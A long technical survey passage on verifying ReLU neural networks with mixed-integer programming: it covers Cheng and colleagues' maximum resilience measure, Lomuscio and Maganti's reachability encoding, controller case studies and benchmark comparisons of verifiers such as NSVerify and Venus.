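In the small network L is 2 and the bound is exact. In general the bound can be far too low, because the steepest polyhedron may be far from any confident input. An overestimate of L still gives a valid but smaller bound, so this is an alternative that takes little computation when the exact value is too hard to compute. The bound also holds for k = 2, since pushing m out of the top two takes at least as much disturbance as pushing it out of first place.

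### One program, two copies of the network

To compute Φ_m, Cheng and colleagues look for the smallest disturbance ε that breaks the guarantee at some confident input a. The solver has to choose both a and ε, whereas in a test of a single image the input is a list of constants. The program must describe what the network does at a, to ensure that the input is confident, and at a + ε, to ensure that enough rivals have caught up.

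It therefore contains two copies of the network with the same weights. Each copy needs its own binary variables, because a and a + ε may lie in different polyhedra. In the small network, both ReLUs are off at (−0.1, 0), while the first is on at (0.55, 0.65). A network with n ReLUs therefore needs up to 2n binary variables. Katz and colleagues had also used two copies for their global property. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022), Wang, Huang and Zhu credit Cheng and colleagues with turning the version for classifiers into a MILP.

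The program minimises e1 + e2 + … + ed subject to these constraints:

- f_m(a) ≥ f_j(a) + ln α for every rival class j
- f_j(a + ε) ≥ f_m(a + ε) − M·(1 − c_j) for every rival class j, where c_j is 0 or 1
- the sum of all c_j is at least k
- e_i ≥ ε_i and e_i ≥ −ε_i for every input i
- the constraints that describe the network, once for a and once for a + ε

The absolute values |ε_i| are not linear, so the program uses a variable e_i in place of each one. Each e_i must be at least as large as both ε_i and −ε_i, and since the program minimises the sum of the e_i, each equals |ε_i| at the optimum.

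The variables c_j select which rivals must score at least as high as m after the disturbance. If c_j = 1, the second constraint enforces this for class j. If c_j = 0, the large constant M ensures that the constraint has no effect. Writing out every possible set of k rivals instead would need far more constraints when there are many classes.

The ln α in the first constraint lets the program leave out the softmax layer without any approximation. The definition compares p_m(a) with α·p_j(a), and both probabilities have the same positive denominator. Multiplying by it gives e^f_m ≥ α·e^f_j, and taking logarithms gives the equivalent constraint f_m ≥ ln α + f_j. This works only because the definition uses ratios. A requirement such as "the probability of m is at least 0.95" involves the sum of all the exponentials, so with three or more classes no finite set of linear constraints can express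 it exactly.

The optimum of this program equals Φ_m for ReLU networks. The solver also returns the input a and its disturbed version, and Cheng and colleagues suggest adding such inputs to the training data. Repeated queries to an SMT solver could approach the same value, but Cheng and colleagues considered it unclear how well that would scale to complex networks.

### Encoding the neurons

For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output x, Cheng and colleagues introduce a binary variable b, which is 1 if the ReLU is on, and a big-M constant. M must be so large that z is never below −M and x is never above M. They then write six constraints:

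- x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z
- z ≤ b·M and z ≥ −(1 − b)·M
- x ≤ z + (1 − b)·M and x ≤ b·M

When b = 1, the constraints x ≥ z and x ≤ z give x = z, and z cannot be negative. When b = 0, the constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 give x = 0, and z cannot be positive. The remaining constraints hold in each case because M is large enough.

The two constraints in the middle line are redundant. The constraints z ≤ x and x ≤ b·M imply z ≤ b·M, and 0 ≤ x and x ≤ z + (1 − b)·M imply z ≥ −(1 − b)·M. Both deductions also hold for fractional b, so the two constraints do not tighten the LP relaxation either. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses only the other four. It also uses separate lower and upper limits for z, whereas Cheng and colleagues, like Lomuscio and Maganti in the same year, use one M for both. With a single M, a ReLU whose pre-activation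 ranges from −1 to 100 gets limits of −100 and 100.

A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of four numbers. Cheng and colleagues split this calculation into three comparisons, one within each of two pairs of inputs and one between the larger values from each pair. They encode each comparison with three binary variables, for a total of nine per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues use one binary variable per input, four in all, and drop any input whose upper limit is below another input's lower limit.

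Some networks use the arctangent as an activation function. Like the logistic function, it is a smooth curve that linear constraints cannot describe exactly. For pre-activations between −1 and 1, Cheng and colleagues use a formula from signal processing,

arctan z ≈ (π/4)·z + 0.273·z·(1 − |z|),

whose error stays below 0.0038. At z = 0.5 it gives 0.461, while the true value is 0.464. A binary variable distinguishes positive from negative z and so removes the absolute value. For larger z they add a variable u with u·z = 1. This u lies between −1 and 1, so the formula applies to it, and for positive z the arctangent of z is π/2 minus the arctangent of u. The formula and the condition u·z = 1 both contain products of variables, so the program is no longer a MILP and needs a solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

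To account for the error, the program allows each arctangent neuron a small range of outputs around the formula's value, much as Pulina and Tacchella did with their boxes. Minimising over this larger set of behaviours gives a result of at most Φ_m, so an engineer who relies on it errs on the safe side. Cheng and colleagues report no separate results for arctangent networks.

### Choosing M

Because a needlessly large M weakens the LP relaxation, Cheng and colleagues compute interval bounds before the search. Suppose a neuron's inputs x_j lie between known limits Lo(x_j) and Up(x_j). The lowest possible pre-activation uses the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative weight:

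Lo(z) = Σ min(w_j·Lo(x_j), w_j·Up(x_j)),

where the bias counts as an input that is always 1. The highest value, Up(z), uses max instead of min. The output of the ReLU then lies between max(0, Lo(z)) and max(0, Up(z)), and these limits serve as inputs to the calculation for the next layer. M can be the larger of −Lo(z) and Up(z). If Lo(z) is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, and if Up(z) is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases it needs no binary variable.

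In the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, so M = 2 is enough. Both neurons are unstable and need binary variables. If we test only the input (0.5, 0) and change each coordinate by at most 0.1, both pre-activations lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ReLUs are always on, so the program needs no binary variables. A measure that covers all inputs loses most of this advantage, because its first copy must allow the entire input domain.

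Interval bounds also get looser from layer to layer, because they treat the neurons of a layer as independent. Each hidden neuron of the small network can output 2, so the interval bound on s is 4. But the first neuron outputs 2 only at (1, 1), where the second outputs 0, and the true maximum of s is 2.

Cheng and colleagues recover some of this loss by looking back over several layers at once. For each neuron, they set up a much smaller MILP that contains, for instance, only the two preceding layers, and maximise the neuron's value. On the small network, this would find the true maximum of 2 for s. The small programs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel. Cheng and colleagues warn that the results are correct bounds only if the solver finishes. This warning applies to the best solution found so far. If the solver stops early, its relaxation bound is still valid, though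 looser.

They also make the solver split on neurons in early layers first. The state of a neuron in the first hidden layer depends only on the input and affects every neuron after it, so fixing it early can determine the states of many later neurons.

To speed up the full program, Cheng and colleagues first compute an upper bound on Φ_m. The solver finds any one confident input, then holds it fixed and computes the smallest disturbance that breaks the guarantee there. Each step uses a single copy of the network. Since Φ_m is the minimum over all confident inputs, it cannot exceed this value, and the solver can discard every branch that cannot yield a smaller one. They also require the sum of the ε_i to lie between minus and plus this value. That constraint adds little, because the limit on the sum of the absolute values already implies it.

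### Results for single images

Cheng and colleagues trained their test networks with ConvNetJS, a browser-based neural network library, and solved the MILPs with the commercial solver CPLEX. To measure the effect of their encoding, they began with an easier task than maximum resilience. They fixed one input and asked whether a disturbance within a limit δ could push its class out of the top two. This needs only one copy of the network. As written, δ limits the sum of all pixel changes, but such small values would make more sense as limits on each pixel, as in the earlier work on which they modeled the test.

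Twenty of the queries concerned digit classifiers with 100 or 200 hidden neurons. Each run had 12 threads (parallel strands of computation) and a limit of one hour. A selection shows the range:

| Hidden neurons | Digit class | δ | Such a disturbance | M = 10,000 throughout | Interval bounds | With look-back and early layers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.075 | does not exist | 478 s | 187 s | 35 s |
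| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | does not exist | timeout | timeout | 2,016 s |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | exists | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 328 s |
| 200 | 0 | 0.05 | does not exist | timeout | timeout | 66 s |
| 200 | 1 | 0.05 | exists | timeout | 261 s | 3,198 s |
| 200 | 2 | 0.025 | does not exist | timeout | timeout | 54 s |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 | unknown | timeout | timeout | timeout |

With M = 10,000 everywhere, eight of the twenty queries timed out. Interval bounds reduced this to seven, and the heuristics to two, both on the larger network. Four of the five queries that finished only with the heuristics took between one and about two minutes. Cheng and colleagues report that their heuristics gave a speedup of about two orders of magnitude. The largest speedup in these results is a factor of at least 66, for a query that had timed out and then finished in 54 seconds.

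Compared with interval bounds alone, the heuristics slowed down all six queries where a disturbance exists and sped up ten of the twelve where none does. Good bounds help the solver close branches, which is most of the work in proving that no disturbance exists. When the solver only has to find one disturbance, it may do so before it needs good bounds. Solving the small MILPs also takes time. No query with look-back finished in less than 16 seconds, although six had taken under three seconds without it.

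Interval bounds on their own sped up only one of the five queries that took more than two minutes with M = 10,000 but still finished within the hour. Tjeng and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues computed the bounds for the whole input domain, even when the query concerned a tiny region around one image, which is a likely reason for the small benefit. When Tjeng and colleagues made their own verifier ignore the smaller region, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Using one M in place of separate lower and upper limits raised it to 77 minutes, most of which went into computing bounds.

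Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of threads on the digit network with 200 hidden neurons. Adding threads clearly sped up the computation up to 32 threads, especially on queries that were slow with few threads, but going from 32 to 64 hardly helped. The gains continued to higher thread counts on a network with 400 hidden neurons and when computing resilience itself. Cheng and colleagues suspect that once a problem is simple enough, there is too little work left to divide among more threads.

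The encoding is also useful for other questions. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (September 2017) describes a study of networks that suggest how a car should move on a highway. The property to verify was that a network never suggests a high leftward speed when another vehicle is on the left. Several networks were trained on the same data, but not all of them satisfied this property.

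### Results for maximum resilience

The results for Φ_m itself cover much smaller networks, and none of them classifies images. The smallest has 15 hidden neurons and controls an agent in a simple game. Nine sensors measure its distance to apples, poison and walls, which makes 27 inputs. For one of its actions, Cheng and colleagues computed Φ at four values of α, each in less than half a second. Dividing each result by ln α allows a comparison with the lower bound:

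| α | ln α | Φ | Φ / ln α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.1537 | 1.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.3006 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.7666 | 1.89 |
| 1.7 | 0.531 | 1.2730 | 2.40 |

If the bound (ln α)/L were exact, the ratio in the last column would always equal 1/L. The ratio is nearly constant for the two lowest values of α, and its value of 1.61 implies that L is at least 0.62. The ratio rises at higher α, where the confident inputs lie further from any tie and a disturbance has to cross regions in which the logit gaps change more slowly than they do near the tie.

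A straight line through the first two results, plotted against ln α, would reach almost exactly zero at α = 1. Cheng and colleagues had hoped that a higher k would help keep the measure above zero. With k = 2, the measure is zero only if three classes tie for first place for some input, and these figures suggest that such a tie exists in this network.

Φ grows more than eightfold between α = 1.1 and α = 1.7. Even α = 1.7 is a weak requirement, because the network has at least four actions and an action can qualify with a probability of 0.36 or less. A value of Φ is therefore hard to interpret without its α.

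The other networks come from a highway simulation in which a controller decides whether to change lane, accelerate or brake. Each has 70 hidden neurons, and Cheng and colleagues used 360-fold parallelisation:

| Inputs | Class | α | Φ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 4.02 | 11.35 | 7 minutes |
| 30 | 3 | 78.03 | 69.91 | 1.4 minutes |
| 45 | 2 | 13.53 | 7.62 | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 2 | 2.27 | 0.81 | 37 minutes |

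These times depend on the choice of α. A high α shrinks the search by excluding most of the input domain, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes relies on this to scale. They use a simpler MILP, with one copy of the network, to find the highest α that any input reaches, and they set α closer to that maximum for the harder problems. The value 69.91 applies only to inputs for which the controller scores its chosen action at least 78 times as high as every alternative, and these may be a very small share of the inputs it receives on the road.

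Later experiments confirm that the two-copy program quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Wang and colleagues used such a program to compute exactly how far a small disturbance at any input can move a network's output. On a four-core machine, this took 0.8 seconds with 16 hidden neurons and 74 seconds with 32. With 64, the solver had not produced an answer after 24 hours.

Cheng and colleagues present the measure as a way to compare networks, but their results include no such comparison. No two networks share an α. Ξ also requires every Φ_m at one α, which they do not report for any network.

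### A contract between sensors and network

The most practical argument for maximum resilience is that it lets two teams work separately. The sensor team guarantees that total sensor error stays below Φ, and the network team proves that errors of that size do no harm. Cheng and colleagues call this an assume-guarantee interface and expect it to make the safety case for an autonomous vehicle more modular. *Safe AI* (2022) describes the reverse calculation, in which an engineer works out how resilient the perception network has to be for the whole system to be safe.

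With k = 1, a car can apply the contract to its disturbed sensor reading, although the contract requires the network to be confident at the undisturbed input, which the car never has. This works because the definition covers all inputs, including the reading. If the network is confident of class m at the reading and the sensor error is below Φ_m, then the undisturbed input differs from the reading by less than Φ_m, so the network assigns it to m as well. In the small network with α = 2, the reading (0.2, 0.1) gives class A a lead of 0.8, which is more than ln 2, or 0.69. If the total sensor error is below 0.35, the network also assigns the undisturbed input to class A. The car needs to check only the network's confidence, which takes almost no computation.

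Proofs about single images cannot replace this contract, because nobody knows the readings in advance, and Wang and colleagues point out that verifying each one as it arrives takes too long for most practical systems. With k = 2, though, the contract is much weaker, since another class may already rank above m. No version of the contract shows that the decision is correct, because a network can be confident and resilient and still be wrong.

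Φ_m is a minimum over every input in the domain, which is its strength but also leads to the main objection to it. For images, nearly all of the domain is meaningless noise, so one input that no camera will ever record can determine the value for the whole class.

A high α does not reliably exclude such inputs. Cheng and colleagues cite *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognisable images that leading classifiers labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a reason. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a polyhedron and stays there. The logits are affine in that polyhedron, so the gap between the top two normally keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100 per cent.

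Image pixels have a limited range, so this proof does not apply to them directly, but the effect persists. Hein and colleagues scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a digit classifier's confidence was almost 100 per cent, then clipped the values to the permitted range. Its confidence still exceeded 95 per cent on 98.7 per cent of the images. Its average confidence was 46 per cent on ordinary noise and 100 per cent on noise they had adjusted to maximise confidence. The adjusted noise is more relevant because a MILP solver also searches the whole domain for the worst input it can find.

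This does not prove that noise determines Φ in practice, and Cheng and colleagues do not show the inputs at which their minima occur. A large Φ is reassuring because a guarantee for all inputs includes the realistic ones, but a small Φ may reflect either a real weakness or an irrelevant input, and Φ alone is not enough to tell which. Restricting the definition to meaningful inputs would solve this, but as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe about their own measure, there is generally no formal description of those inputs.

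A partial substitute is to describe the inputs by their effect on the network. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) proposes recording the values that the neurons of one layer take on the training data, and verifying the rest of the network only for values in that range, which leaves out unstructured noise. The proof then holds only for inputs that produce values in the range, so a monitor has to check each input during operation and raise a warning when a value falls outside it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the simplest version, in which the monitor stores the smallest and largest value of each neuron with a small margin added. If the margin is too narrow, harmless new situations trigger warnings, and if it is too wide, the range to be verified includes noise again.

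## Lomuscio and Maganti: can this output occur?

Maximum resilience applies to classifiers, but many networks control machines, and an engineer may want to rule out a particular command in a particular situation. Lomuscio and Maganti, at Imperial College London, based their method on reachability analysis, which is used in software verification to check whether a program can get from its initial states to a faulty one. For a neural network, they replaced the initial states with a set of inputs and the faulty states with a set of outputs. The work began as a student project, and Maganti's *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks* gives the full proofs and many results that the joint paper leaves out.

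### The definition and the theorem

A set of outputs O is reachable from a set of inputs I if some x in I has an output f(x) in O. This definition allows any sets, including some that no program can search, such as the irrational numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore require both sets to be linearly definable, meaning that a finite list of linear equations and non-strict inequalities describes each set exactly, so a query for outputs where one action scores lower than another also counts ties.

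For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output x, they introduce a binary variable δ, which is 1 if the ReLU is off, and write four constraints:

- x ≥ z
- x ≤ z + M·δ
- x ≥ 0
- x ≤ M·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the constraints force x = z with z ≥ 0, and if δ = 1, they force x = 0 with z ≤ 0. A neuron without a ReLU, as in most output layers, needs only the equation x = z.

The complete program contains the constraints for I, every layer and O. Its objective is the constant 0 because only feasibility matters. The central theorem is that O is reachable from I exactly when this program has a feasible solution.

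For the first direction of the proof, suppose that O is reachable. Then the network maps some input in I to an output in O. We run the network on this input, give every variable the value of its corresponding neuron, and set δ to 0 for each ReLU with a positive pre-activation and to 1 for the others. All the constraints then hold, so the program has a solution.

Now suppose the program has a solution. Every δ is 0 or 1, so by the two cases above, each ReLU's output variable equals max(0, z). It follows, layer by layer, that the network's output variables equal f applied to the input variables. The constraints for I and O also hold, so the input is a witness.

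Only the first direction needs a large M. If M is too small, every solution still gives a real witness, but the program may exclude other witnesses, so a false property can appear to be proved. Suppose the inputs of the small network can be up to 0.7 from zero and M is 0.5. Each hidden neuron can then output at most 0.5 in the program, so s cannot exceed 1.0, although the real network gives s = 1.4 at (0.7, 0). In Maganti's software, the user chooses M, and the recommended value is the smallest that works for the problem.

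Lomuscio and Maganti call their program a linear program, but its binary variables make it a MILP. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas solving MILPs is NP-complete, as Maganti acknowledges. The theorem shows only whether a given output can occur, with a witness if it can. It does not describe the rest of the output set, which other methods compute.

### A query on the small network

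Can s reach 1.2 in the small network when each input lies within 0.5 of zero? Both pre-activations lie between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. The program is:

- Inputs: −0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5
- First ReLU: h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + δ1, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 1 − δ1
- Second ReLU: h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + δ2, h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 1 − δ2
- Output: s = h1 + h2 and s ≥ 1.2

The solver starts with the LP relaxation, in which the binary variables δ1 and δ2 may be fractions. Adding the two upper limits on h1 gives 2·h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 1, and the same step for h2 gives 2·h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1. Together they give s ≤ x1 + 1, which is at most 1.5. The relaxation reaches 1.5 at the input (0.5, 0) with δ1 = δ2 = 0.25, so it cannot rule out an output of 1.2, and the solver has to branch.

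With δ1 = 1, h1 is 0 and s equals h2, which is at most 1, so that branch closes. With δ1 = 0, the relaxation still allows s = 1.5, so the solver also splits on δ2. Both of these branches close because s equals h1 when δ2 = 1 and 2·x1 when δ2 = 0, and each is at most 1. The solver has now proved with five linear programs that s cannot reach 1.2. A needlessly large M would not change this answer, but with M = 10 the first relaxation would allow s to reach 10.5.

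### One encoding, published twice

Cheng and colleagues use a binary variable b that is 1 when the ReLU is on, so b = 1 − δ. Two of their six constraints are redundant, as the previous section showed. Substituting 1 − δ for b in the other four gives x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ z + M·δ and x ≤ M·(1 − δ), which are Lomuscio and Maganti's constraints. The substitution also works for fractional values, so the two encodings have the same LP relaxation when they use the same M.

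Cheng and colleagues compute a value of M for each neuron from interval bounds, while Lomuscio and Maganti only require M to be a "sufficiently large" constant. A follow-up by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, refers readers to Cheng and colleagues for the choice of M but still uses a fixed large constant.

Maganti also tried an encoding that needs no M. It writes x = z + p with p ≥ 0 and requires that either p or x is zero, using a special type of constraint that many MILP solvers support. In rough experiments this was slower on most of the problems but faster on a classifier of handwritten digits.

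### Slack for rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers round their results. A tiny rounding error can make a constraint appear to fail when it actually holds. The solver may then report that a dangerous output is unreachable even though some input produces it.

To prevent this, Lomuscio and Maganti give each neuron a slack variable ε ≥ 0 and loosen two of the constraints:

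- x ≥ z − ε
- x ≤ z + M·δ + ε

The new objective is to minimise the sum of the slack variables, and another constraint keeps that sum below a tolerance. Lomuscio and Maganti set the tolerance to 10^−6, about ten times the relative rounding error of 32-bit numbers. For networks with binary inputs they used 10^−4, because of the way solvers handle binary variables. The tolerance alone would be enough to decide the query, but minimising the sum leads the solver to a solution that matches the real network as closely as possible.

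Every exact solution is still allowed, with all slack at zero, so the change can only add solutions. This helps prevent false proofs of safety but causes occasional false alarms. For example, suppose the inputs of the small network can be up to 0.5999997 from zero. The true maximum of s is then 1.1999994, but a total slack of 0.0000006 is enough to reach 1.2, so the program reports a witness. Running the network on that input shows that s is actually below 1.2.

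The tolerance is a rule of thumb, with no proof that the solver's rounding errors stay below it. Researchers later found cases where rounding caused supposedly exact verifiers to give wrong verdicts.

### The cart-pole controller

Lomuscio and Maganti's main case study is a standard control problem in which a cart has to balance a hinged pole while staying on a track that runs from −2.4 to 2.4. At each time step, a network with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs takes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity as inputs. It predicts the long-term reward, or Q-value, of pushing the cart to the right and of pushing it to the left with a force of 10 newtons. The controller applies the push with the higher Q-value.

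They checked four specifications, each of which requires the Q-value for pushing right to exceed the other by some margin:

| Cart | Pole | Required margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred and still | Leans 5° to the right, not rotating | 100 | holds |
| Within 0.5 of the centre, speed at most 0.2 | Leans 4° to 5° to the right, angular velocity at most 0.1 | 100 | holds |
| At −2 or further left, speed at most 0.2 | Leans 1.5° to 2° to the right, angular velocity at most 0.25 | 10 | holds |
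| At −2 or further left, speed at most 0.4 | Between 2° to the right and 1° to the left, angular velocity between 0 and 0.1 | 10 | violated |

The specification for the centred, still cart covers a single state, so one run of the network would have been enough to check it. The other specifications cover infinitely many states.

The counterexample has the cart at −2.0, moving left at 0.4, with the pole leaning 0.15° to the right and an angular velocity of 0.1. Gurobi found it in 0.04 seconds. Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that the controller pushes the cart in the wrong direction there, but the violated specification shows only that the output for pushing right does not exceed the output for pushing left by 10. It could still be higher by a smaller margin, and the controller would then push right. A query with a margin of zero would have tested the direction.

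They also suggest that testing could have taken much longer to reveal the fault. That is possible, but they ran no such tests, and a single counterexample does not show how large the faulty region is.

### The other benchmarks

Lomuscio and Maganti also checked three other controllers and parts of two classifiers, using Gurobi on a desktop computer. Maganti's report gives the outcome of each query:

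| Network | Layer sizes | Binary variables | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | 31–42 | 3 properties hold, 1 violated | up to 0.04 s |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 115–118 | 2 hold, 1 violated; 1 stress test with a witness | 0.02–0.06 s |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 41–48 | 2 hold, 1 violated; 1 stress test with a witness | 0.02–0.65 s |
| Acrobot, desired properties | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 152–162 | 1 holds, 1 violated | 0.48 and 0.66 s |
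| Acrobot, large region | same | 173 | unreachable | 3.31 s |
| Acrobot, very large region | same | 192 | unreachable | 47.28 s |
| Reuters news articles | 1000, 512, 46 | 526 | witness found | 40.30 s |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 4608, 128, 10 | 128 | witness found | 8.54 s |

The mountain car has a weak engine and must first roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The acrobot is a two-part pendulum that must swing its tip above a certain height. The stress tests have no practical meaning and only force the solver to search much of the input space.

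All four controllers violated at least one property that Maganti wanted them to have. For example, the mountain-car network does not always push left to gain momentum when the car is on the right-hand hill and not moving right. Each property desired for the acrobot is an order of preference among three actions, and checking it takes three separate programs.

The number of binary variables alone does not explain the times. The mountain-car programs have more than twice as many as the pendulum programs but took at most 0.06 seconds. Maganti suspects they are easy because they have only two inputs. The slowest query was a proof that no witness exists in a very large region of the acrobot's six-dimensional input space.

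The pendulum and acrobot networks receive the sine and cosine of each angle, which Maganti approximated with linear pieces. The theorem is exact for the network but does not cover this approximation. To show that the pendulum network can apply a torque of 1, the solver returned an input with a cosine of 0.81 and a sine of 0.55. The squares of these numbers add up to 0.96 instead of the 1 required of a true cosine and sine. No angle produces this input, so the result shows only that the network can output 1 on nearly realistic inputs.

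The two classifier results show little about verification in practice. The Reuters network sorts news articles by topic from 1,000 binary inputs, and Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of them. From the digit classifier they encoded only the last hidden layer and the output layer, leaving out the convolutional and max-pooling layers. The 4,608 inputs in that program are therefore intermediate values, and the solver's witness need not correspond to any image. In both cases they left out softmax and tested an output they already knew was reachable. Lomuscio and Maganti present these runs only as tests of speed.

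### Reachability and adversarial examples

Lomuscio and Maganti argue that their formulation is more general than a search for adversarial examples. Such a search is indeed a special case, in which I contains the inputs near a given one and O contains the outputs where another class scores highest. Their program also covers every activation pattern, so it can prove that no adversarial example exists. Bastani and colleagues' linear program cannot do this because it considers only the activation pattern of the reference input.

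The theorem does not cover disturbances measured by Euclidean distance, because a Euclidean ball is not linearly definable. Finding the nearest adversarial example takes repeated queries, and maximum resilience would also need two copies of the network. Reluplex accepts the same kind of query, so generality does not distinguish the method from it. Lomuscio and Maganti point out that the ACAS Xu properties use linearly definable sets. They contribute the proof that the integer program and the reachability question always have the same answer.

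### Controllers in a loop

A reachability query about a controller covers a single decision. Each action changes the environment and therefore the next input, so decisions that look harmless individually may together cause a failure. Maganti's report models this loop by adding constraints that define the environment's next state in terms of its current state and the action.

The laws of motion for a pendulum contain a sine, which linear constraints cannot express. Maganti trained small ReLU networks to imitate such functions and encoded them in the same way as the controller. The alternative was to divide each function into linear pieces. The cart-pole has six non-linear operations, so at about 20 pieces each, this would have taken 120 extra binary variables. The imitating networks also need binary variables, and Maganti did not compare the two approaches in detail.

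To follow the pendulum over many steps, Maganti enclosed the possible states after each step in a polygon and started the next step from that polygon. If a new polygon lies inside an earlier one, the states can never leave the region already covered. In the largest successful example, the pendulum started between 60° on one side of upright and 22.5° on the other, with an angular velocity of at most 0.5 radians per second. After 23 steps and 45 seconds of computation, Maganti showed that the pendulum eventually stays within 90° of upright. This is a generous definition of stability, and even so the last polygon extended to 85° on one side. The polygon method also works only for systems with two state variables.

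Akintunde and colleagues instead put n copies of the controller and environment into a single MILP, with the output of each step as the input of the next. This program has a solution exactly when the system can reach the target states after n steps. They implemented the method in a tool called NSVerify and tested it on a pendulum. Each step added about 1,214 constraints and 973 variables, of which 246 were binary. Queries about one step took 0.06 seconds, while queries about eight steps, which cover only 0.4 seconds of motion at 20 steps per second, took between 77 and 150 seconds.

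NSVerify also showed that the controller was asymmetric. When the pendulum was leaning and rotating to the right, the tool proved that the pendulum's angular velocity could not exceed a certain limit at the next step. In the mirror-image test on the left, it found a violation. However, the reported starting angle of −0.049 radians lies outside the range that Akintunde and colleagues give for the test, so either the range or the example must contain an error.

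A larger problem is that the tool verifies only a model of the environment. Akintunde and colleagues allow any measure of the model's error, including the average over a sample, which does not limit the worst-case error. They also acknowledge that the effect of this error grows with the number of steps. A proof that the model never reaches a dangerous state therefore does not yet prove that the real pendulum never will.

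For an unlimited number of steps, they propose computing the reachable states for longer and longer runs until no new ones appear, which may never happen. In a non-deterministic environment, where the same action can have several outcomes, reachability over unlimited steps is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* and restricted their method to properties that concern a limited number of steps.

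The same restriction makes it possible to verify controllers with memory. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) replaced a recurrent network with a feed-forward network that behaves identically for a fixed number of steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) verifies such controllers against properties written in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "the pole eventually stays upright". Maganti had already proposed using LTL for controllers without memory.

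### The speed claim and the Venus verifier

Lomuscio and Maganti also believed that their encoding was significantly faster than the one Katz and colleagues gave to Gurobi in the Reluplex paper. They could not test this because Katz and colleagues had not released their networks. Ehlers released the networks used to test Planet, but too late for Maganti's project.

Lomuscio and Maganti's evidence was that Katz and colleagues had reported results for at most 300 ReLUs, while their own method handled "more than 500 with ease". But the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to how difficult a query is. Their network with more than 500 was the Reuters classifier, which has one hidden layer, and its query had a known witness and 950 fixed inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers, and interval bounds become looser with every layer.

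A later experiment by the same group did not include Katz and colleagues' Gurobi encoding, so it leaves the speed claim open. It does show how a tool based on Lomuscio and Maganti's method performs on the ACAS Xu networks. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, introduced a new verifier, Venus, and compared it with three others. One was NSVerify, which had grown out of the 2017 code. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and Neurify combines bounds on the neurons with repeated splitting of the problem. Each query had a limit of one hour, and each set of queries had a limit of 24 hours. The number of queries solved was:

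| Verifier | ACAS Xu (172 queries) | MNIST digits (100) | CIFAR-10 photographs (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 170 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurify | 167 | 65 | 76 |
| Marabou | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| NSVerify | 6 | 95 | 100 |

The lowest numbers make the differences look larger than they are. NSVerify used all of its 24 hours on ACAS Xu, and because each failure took an hour, it probably attempted only about 30 of the 172 queries. Marabou likewise probably attempted about 24 of the 100 queries in each image set. NSVerify still clearly struggled with the ACAS Xu networks, but it did far better on the image classifiers, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs instead of five.

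Venus keeps the 2017 encoding but gives each neuron its own lower and upper limits in place of a common M. It also looks for dependencies, which are pairs of ReLUs where the state of one determines the state of the other. In the small network, suppose x1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU can be on or off, but the two pre-activations add up to 2·x1, which is at least 0.2. They cannot both be negative, so if one ReLU is off, the other must be on.

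Venus adds this fact to the MILP as the constraint δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, using Lomuscio and Maganti's δ. Each dependency rules out a quarter of all activation patterns. Venus searches for dependencies during branch and bound, because fixing some ReLUs tightens the limits on others and reveals new dependencies. The search takes time, so Venus runs it at only a small fraction of the points where the solver allows it.

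Botoeva and colleagues attribute the improvement on ACAS Xu to input splitting, in which Venus repeatedly halves the range of one input and solves a separate MILP for each part. Smaller ranges leave fewer unstable neurons. Dependencies do not explain the gain, because Venus ran those queries with its dependency techniques switched off. Splitting works well with five inputs but poorly with the 784 pixels of a digit image, where a few splits hardly restrict the input and many splits create too many parts. On the digits, Venus solved 98 of the 100 queries with the big-M encoding alone. With its other techniques, it solved all 100 and cut the total time from 13,555 to 5,953 seconds.

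## Exact safe radii, for one input and for all inputs

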